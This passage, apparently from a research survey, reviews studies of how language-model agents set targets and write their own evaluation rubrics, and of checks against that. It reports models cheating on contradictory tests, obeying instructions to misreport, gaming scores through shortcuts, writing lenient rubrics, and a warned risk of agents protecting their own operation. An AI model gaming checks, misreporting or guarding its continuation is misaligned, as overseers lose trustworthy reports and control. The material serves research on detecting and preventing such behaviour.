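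Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine contracts in a row for programming tasks. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its earlier failures, though its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents overestimated their success rate even after completing tasks, putting it at 77% when it was 22%.

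Overconfidence counteracts slack, but it also weakens truth-inducing pay. Suppose the model that can build seven features honestly expects to build nine and names nine as its target. Under the Soviet formula with a planners' figure of five, it gains 8 for the target and loses 8 for the shortfall, whereas naming seven would have earned it 4. The scheme worked well on students partly because they could easily forecast their output.

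Training could correct the error of setting targets too high, since such targets would receive less reward. The developer can also find out what a model can do by running it on the same tasks hundreds of times, which no employer can do with a worker. Truth-inducing pay may then be unnecessary, because it significantly reduced slack in people only when their superior did not know what they could do.

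### A cost of effort

A model does not get tired, but long work uses tokens, and a developer can limit or penalise their use. If the reward includes such a penalty, an easy target lets the model avoid some of it, much as an easy target saves a worker effort. Without the penalty, the model may still gain from an easy target, but it has no reason to work less than it can.

People tend to do better with specific, difficult goals and feedback on their progress. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore expected coding agents to use a limited token budget better if they knew about it. On 136 program-repair tasks, each run four times, the agents succeeded in 73.5% of runs with practically no limit and 53.5% with a limit they didn't know about. Telling them the limit raised this to 57.9%, but giving them an unrelated sentence of similar length instead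 raised it to 60.7%. Without that comparison, telling them the limit would have seemed to help. A running count of the remaining tokens made no clear difference either.

A token limit is a constraint, not a goal, so this tests goal-setting only indirectly. It does fit with *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that motivational prompts only moderately affected how fully models used their abilities.

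### A concern for honesty or reputation

People exploit leeway less than they could, partly because they dislike lying. Training can give a model a similar reluctance, but instructions seem to override it more easily. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. Other people and four language models then acted as the agent. A second experiment used the same method for declaring taxable income. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Of the safeguards tested, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance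 the most.

These models are now old, and the study measured obedience, not dishonesty for the model's own benefit. Such self-interested dishonesty was rare in *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026), which simulated a trading firm using Llama 3.3. Traders misreported their positions in 4 of 1,200 decisions when a manager used the reports to divide up capital, and in 23 of 1,200 when a false report could gain them nothing. Self-interest would predict more misreporting in the first case, though the researchers did not establish that lying would have benefited the traders there.

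Models' statements about cheating are also a poor guide to their behavior. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), seven models answering as themselves chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 workplace dilemmas. Five of them then attempted programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never chosen a shortcut, cheated in 86% of attempts, and two other models cheated in 65% and 69%. Two Claude models never cheated. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no clear effect, which is discouraging for anyone relying on reputation to prevent cheating. But the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts when a sentence in the instructions gave the specification priority over the tests, so much of the earlier cheating may have come from unclear instructions.

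The finding that people are more honest when stating a fact than when making an offer could still carry over to models trained to be honest. Researchers would have to test this by observing the proposals models make, because questionnaires appear to reveal less about models than they did about students.

### A future in which targets rise

An agent working on a single task faces no later target that its current results could raise. When an agent is trained on rewards over several rounds, the developer sets the weight on future rewards, and the ratchet formula applies directly. It is much harder to know how much weight an agent with memory gives to future rewards.

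Ozer and Nti measured models' discount rates by asking them to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure multiplied the rates by 2.8 in a new conversation and by 12.6 when the sentence followed an earlier set of answers. People's discount rates are stable enough over a year that psychologists treat them as a trait. A model whose rate shifts this much might hold back effort in one conversation but not in the next.

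Su proposes deliberately giving agents a stake in the future by letting them keep their memory and earn resources through good results. Su warns that an agent with something to lose may try to protect its own continued operation. The evidence that such a stake would improve agents' work is weak, because removing the long-term incentive from Su's simulation changed the return on resources by only 0.1%.

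### A budgeting experiment for language models

No one appears to have run a standard budgeting experiment on language models. The nearest study, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), let people and models choose which potions to brew in a game. Some recipes had two ingredients and others had four, and neither people nor models earned anything extra for learning them. People chose the easier potions 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62%, Qwen3 32B 88% and GPT-5 93%. GPT-5 mostly repeated one potion it had mastered. It succeeded in 87% of its attempts but scored only 22% on a surprise test covering all the potions, compared with 64% for people. Some models therefore choose easy goals even without an incentive, so a budgeting experiment would need to measure that tendency first.

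Such an experiment could have four steps.

1. The model solves many batches of puzzles under a fixed token limit, while a program counts the correct answers. This measures what it can do.
2. The model forecasts its next result, knowing that the forecast has no consequences.
3. The model proposes a target under one of three pay rules: a flat rate, the ordinary rule that favours low targets, or a truth-inducing rule. Further runs replace the description of the rule with an unrelated sentence of the same length.
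4. The model solves another batch, and the program calculates what it has earned.

The model's forecast is necessary because comparing its target only with its measured ability can miss slack when the model overestimates its ability. Suppose a model solves 15 puzzles on average, predicts it will solve 18, and proposes a target of 15. The target matches its ability but is 17% below its forecast.

The researchers could then change one condition at a time.

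| Change | Prediction if the human finding carries over |
|---|---|
| The ordinary rule replaces the truth-inducing one | Targets fall further below forecasts |
| Another model will do the work and receive the reward | Slack disappears |
| A reviewer can send the proposal back | Slack falls by about half |
| The model states what it expects instead of offering a target | Slack falls |
| The next target rises by 40% of any excess | First-round output falls, if the model values later rounds |

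Researchers should run all of this twice, first with the payoffs only described in the instructions, and then with a separate copy of the model trained on the earnings from each rule. Described payoffs would probably influence some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, much more than others. Training should have a clearer effect. Under the ordinary rule, a target of zero always pays the most, so slack should rise towards 100%, which it nearly reached among students with long practice. Under the truth-inducing rule that Hobson and colleagues used, the target should settle at the median of the model's measured output. Finding no slack after a short training run would prove little, because training cannot reinforce low targets that the model never tries.

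This design tests only how high a model sets its target. A second part could compare the criteria a model writes for its own work with those it writes for another model's, as suggested earlier.

### Weak criteria without self-interest

A sceptic would say that economics explains little here, because models write weak criteria even when they have nothing to gain. The coding agents in *TestSuiteBench* did so, and GPT-5 chose easy potions for no reward. Su also concedes that "we cannot pay a language model".

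Training can produce self-serving behaviour in a system that wants nothing. Malenfant gives an example from the same game, in which a model reads its past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions, while the model itself stays unchanged. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a shortcut. The unsafe option always had the highest stated value, so agents could choose the second highest. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success under the new instructions fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under the original ones.

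Selecting for a high score was enough to replace the intended behaviour with one that merely scored well. Selection does not always do this. Under one of three sets of instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 kept paying for the information. The game already contained the shortcut, whereas a model that writes its own criteria could create one.

The sceptic is probably right about most of the weak criteria that researchers have found so far. Economics is more useful for predicting what a model will learn from a reward. As a model improves, accidental gaps in its criteria should shrink or stay the same, but gaps that earn reward should grow, as they may have done in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

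## Which checks work, and at what cost

Rewarding informative criteria removes one reason to write an easy rubric, but it doesn't add requirements that the writer overlooked. A second author might add them, but won't stop a lenient critic from passing unfinished work. Developers therefore have to match each check to the failure they expect. Training experiments provide good support for two fairly cheap checks: using known answers for a small share of tasks, and using a frozen model to screen out bad criteria. Other checks cost more or are less certain to work.

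### A verifier that starts afresh

The simplest protection against incomplete tests is to have someone else write more tests. For *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built and wrote tests for three small services from written specifications: one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. A verifier that could not see the builder's conversation then did the following.

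1. It read only the specification and the name of the program, and wrote tests. The system froze these tests.
2. It read the builder's code, which it could not change, and added more tests.
3. When a test failed, the builder learned which requirement it had broken and with what input, but never saw the test itself. The builder could dispute the result.

Ma and colleagues' agents tailored their work to the tests when they could run them. Hiding the tests makes this harder. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, as in mutation testing, and repeated the experiment five times.

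| Author of the tests | Planted faults caught | Typical extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | None |
| Verifier that saw only the specification | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Verifier that saw the code from the start | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Verifier that worked in both phases | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 as the verifier, in both phases | 85.1% | 70,000 |

All 15 programs passed every hidden test, but the builder's own tests didn't cover everything it had built correctly. The researchers had also feared that the builder might satisfy the tests it could see without following the specification, or that its code and tests might share a misreading, but neither happened.

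For example, the payment service used a key to prevent a repeated request from charging someone twice. The builder correctly tied the key to the user but never tested this, so its tests would have missed a later change that tied the key to a login session instead. The extra tests therefore mainly protected against future changes. Other studies have found the other two failures on harder tasks. The researchers think a strong builder and precise specifications may have prevented them here.

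The benefit was also uneven. On the equipment service, the builder and all the Claude verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults. GPT-5.5 did no better overall than the builder's own tests. The study compared only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of using another company's model from a difference in ability.

The results only partly support writing tests before seeing the code. When the verifier worked both before and after seeing the code, tests from the first phase made 213 of its 220 detections. But those tests had the first chance to catch every fault, and a verifier that read the code from the start did slightly better than one that never read it. The code was correct, so the verifier could not pick up the builder's mistakes from it, as happened with faulty code in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues. Starting from the specification more clearly helped Claude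 notice ambiguities. In 8 of 10 runs it asked whether an empty payment key was valid, and it never asked this when it started from the code.

The main cost besides tokens was false alarms. Only 0.7% of the two-phase verifier's tests wrongly failed a correct program. But if a set has 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ = 0.50

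A rule that blocked a release after any failed test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 cases. The researchers first counted 14 because their own software ran some tests incorrectly, an error they discovered when a builder objected to the results. A builder therefore needs a way to dispute a test, and the person deciding on the release needs to see the dispute as well as the verdict.

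### Attacking a rubric before anyone uses it

An incomplete rubric gives full marks to some bad answers, so searching for those answers is another way to find its gaps. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training starts.

1. A model writes a rubric for a request.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
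3. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge that never sees the rubric checks that the fault is real and serious.
4. If both agree, a repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The change stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process repeats up to seven times and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The improved rubric also checked the location.

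The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers. Across nine test sets, ordinary model-written rubrics were right 70.1% of the time, rubrics from the best competing method 74.0%, and repaired rubrics 77.1%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the repairs then penalised good answers.

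Repaired rubrics also improved training, giving the best result in 13 of 15 cases across three small models and five measures. The researchers also tested the models on hard medical conversations, using doctor-written criteria that had played no part in training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 after training with repaired rubrics, and to 29.6 with ordinary ones.

This check needs many model calls for each rubric, but it runs only once, before training. More than half of the requests stopped early. Its main weakness is that the same model writes the rubric, attacks it, judges the attack and makes the repair. A requirement that this model fails to identify will probably still be missing from the rubric after every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

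A repaired rubric could become too strict, because the loop tests it only on bad answers. Qin and colleagues included 48 answerable questions in their benchmark to detect rubrics that reward refusing to answer. Anyone who attacks a rubric could similarly keep a few good answers and check that they still pass under the repaired version.

Outside criteria need testing too. An early version of Qin and colleagues' own criteria for a question about vitamin D allowed a confident claim that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was insufficient either way. A reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence takes much less work than an attack. Across three models, it reduced failures from 31 to 20 on questions with too little evidence, but only from 27 to 23 on questions where sources conflicted.

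### A rubric writer with opposed interests

An attack before training cannot reveal every shortcut that a model will learn later. EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues, tries to counter shortcuts throughout training by giving the rubric writer a different reward from the generator. Both roles use the same base model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. The writer sees only the request and produces several rubrics. An outside judge then scores every answer on every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

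A rubric's reward has four equal parts: how far apart it scores the answers, how varied its criteria are, how similar it is to an expert rubric, and how much the answers improve when the model uses the rubric being rewarded to revise them. The expert rubric measures that improvement. The first part uses the standard deviation of the scores, as in this example with four answers.

| Criteria in the rubric | Scores of the four answers | Standard deviation |
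|---|---|---|
| All easy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| All impossible | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Useful and of varied difficulty | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.22 |
| One irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

The writer gets nothing from this part of the reward for criteria that are too easy or impossible to meet. Impossible criteria would bring a high reward if the writer simply got more for low scores. But the irrelevant criterion gets the most reward. The expert rubric is meant to prevent this, and when Ding and colleagues removed it, the writer drifted towards safety criteria.

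With the expert rubric, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% of the available points on HealthBench, compared with 27.8% when it trained on fixed expert rubrics. Versions without one or more of the four rewards scored between 29.1% and 34.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.3%, compared with 38.3% with fixed rubrics, but its score for first replies on a test of general conversation fell from 8.04 to 7.48 out of 10.

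The method takes a lot of compute. With four answers and four rubrics, the judge scores 16 pairs for each request, and the model writes 16 revised answers for the judge to score as well. Opposed rewards also don't correct blind spots that the two roles inherit from their shared base model.

Anthropic's coding system was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. But its critic opposed the generator only because it was instructed to be sceptical. This took less work to set up than adversarial training, but gave less protection if the critic became lenient.

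### Withholding some of the criteria

A model can learn a shortcut for satisfying a criterion that never changes. For example, if it opens every answer with a bulleted summary, it may always earn the point for good organisation, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to a request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

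GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, both it and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In ordinary medical training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%, but the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The next table compares ordinary training with a version that left out about half of the criteria. The later figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

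| | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, half left out | Science, all criteria | Science, half left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Stronger judge's later score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Later gap between the two judges, in points | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Leaving out criteria narrowed the gap by 1.9 points in medicine and 7.7 in science, but most of it remained. The highest scores barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than training on with half the criteria left out. Occasional grading by a stronger judge, with a rule to stop when the score falls, may therefore help more than leaving out criteria. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but it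 grades only a small share of the answers. Leaving out criteria needs no extra judging, and a developer can use both methods.

Two criteria that measure nearly the same thing weaken the method. If each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time, and otherwise the shortcut still gets some reward. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did worse than leaving out none, probably because the reward then covered too little of the task. Leaving out half did not improve the smallest model's results in medicine. The researchers ran nearly every version only once.

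They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. In medicine, the stronger judge's later score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. They suspect the extra weight fell on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding a rubric writer for separating answers, unless something else anchors the criteria.

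Withholding criteria makes a rubric harder to exploit but not more complete. If a generator lists five easy features as its criteria and builds them all, it gets full marks no matter which ones the judge leaves out.

### A critic that can reject the rubric

A critic can do worse with a poor rubric than with none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested a critic based on Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult choices between two answers. It was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. They therefore trained a critic to decide whether a rubric was helpful or misleading before relying on it.

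The training used pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The model wrote 16 rubrics for each pair, and the researchers measured how each rubric changed the critic's preference:

margin = log P(chooses the better answer) − log P(chooses the worse answer)

Suppose the critic gives the better answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a log-odds margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this chance to 80% is helpful, with a margin of 1.39. One that lowers it to 30% is misleading, with a margin of −0.85. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the critic still prefers the better answer. The most helpful and most misleading rubrics then serve as training examples for both the rubric writer and the critic. After training, if the critic labels a rubric misleading, it judges the answers again without the rubric.

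When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary critic's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the accuracy of a critic trained to reject bad rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%. This training improved results more than training the writer to produce better rubrics. The method used about 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary critic, but was still about 2 points more accurate when the ordinary critic used the same number of tokens on repeated votes. A weaker model did slightly worse than an ordinary critic when 90% of the rubrics were good, which suggests that it rejected some useful ones.

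This check works better against rubrics with false or irrelevant criteria than against rubrics that set the bar too low. A rubric that lists five easy features gives full marks to a program with five features and to one with seven, so it may hardly change which program the critic picks. The critic was trained on the rubrics with the strongest effects, so it probably had little training in rejecting a rubric whose only fault was what it left out.

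### Checks from organisations

Companies and researchers can use cheaper checks, though the evidence that they work comes mainly from studies of people. One is to set the criteria before work starts, which guards against criteria drift. In hiring experiments, having evaluators commit to criteria in advance removed a bias that depended on changing them. For an AI system, this requires only a dated copy of the rubric that the model generating the outputs cannot edit.

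A fixed rubric can still be too easy, and refusing all changes would prevent people from correcting honest mistakes. Medical researchers may change which outcomes a trial measures if they declare the change. A developer could similarly allow changes to a rubric if someone other than the generator approves them, record the reason for each, and score the work on both the old and new versions.

Comparing an agent with other performers, instead of with its own past, addresses the ratchet effect. In Weitzman's model, an agent whose next target rises by a share λ of its own excess keeps r/(r + λ) of the incentive to do well. If the target instead rises by λ times the average excess of n performers, the agent's own results have only 1/n of the effect, and the incentive that remains is

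1 − (1/n) × λ/(r + λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, this is 20% for an agent on its own and 92% for one in a group of ten. The envelope experiment fits this, since people hardly held back when a pay cut depended on the whole group, at least until they could talk to each other. But ten copies of one model may not count as ten performers, because they have had the same training and might all hold back without communicating. Using different models would help, but it would require running them all on comparable tasks.

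A developer can also promise not to raise the standard for a set period. Suppose good results cannot affect the target for ten rounds, after which the usual adjustment resumes and counts the results from all ten. With the same values, the agent keeps 66% of its incentive in the first round, because the higher target is further away. That share falls back to 20% by the last round, so the agent has more reason to hold back as the adjustment approaches. Ignoring results from the protected period would solve this, but then the developer couldn't use them to set the next target.

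A promise to keep the standard fixed helps only if an agent's rewards or goals extend over many rounds. In ordinary training, it would only preserve criteria that every answer already meets.

### The checks applied to the running example

In the running example, a task needs ten features, the generator can build seven, and it proposes a rubric listing only the five it finds easiest. Suppose the user asked for nine of the features but forgot to mention the tenth, which the generator can't build. A developer could run the following checks in order.

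1. Save the generator's proposal before it starts work.
2. Give the request to a separate model that has not seen the proposal, and have it list the features the user needs. It finds all nine that the request mentions, and the developer adds the four missing ones to the rubric.
3. Have an attacker look for a bad program that would get full marks. It finds that a button labelled "export" would satisfy the export criterion even if it did nothing. The developer changes the criterion to require a file that opens and contains the user's data.
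4. Show the list to the user, who notices that the tenth feature is missing.
5. Freeze the rubric and let the generator build the program.
6. Have a critic that has not seen the generator's conversation test the running program.

The table shows how three possible programs would score at each stage. The second has six working features and an export button that does nothing.

| Rubric | Five easiest features | Six features and a fake export button | All seven features |
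|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's proposal | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| After comparison with the separate list | 5/9 | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| After the attack and repair | 5/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 |
| After the user's review | 5/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 |

The separate list catches the five-item rubric. It would also catch the version that splits five features into ten criteria, because the developer compares features instead of counting criteria. Under the original proposal, the generator gains nothing by building more than five features. After the comparison, it gains by building more, but a fake export button scores as well as a real one until the attack exposes the difference. Freezing the rubric then stops the generator from relabelling its three missing features as future improvements and reporting 7/7.

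The user's review may be the most demanding step because it takes a person's time, but it is the only one here that can find a requirement missing from the request. If the user also overlooks the tenth feature, the seven-feature program is scored out of nine and gets 78% instead of 70%. A separate model can sometimes help by asking the user about unclear points, but not reliably. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, no verifier asked whether an administrator could read everyone's documents.

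The check could also miss a misunderstanding that both models share, or a fault that the critic never tests for. The rubric cannot show whether the generator held back, because it measures what the program does. If the generator could build eight features but delivers seven, it scores 7/10, the same as if seven were its best.
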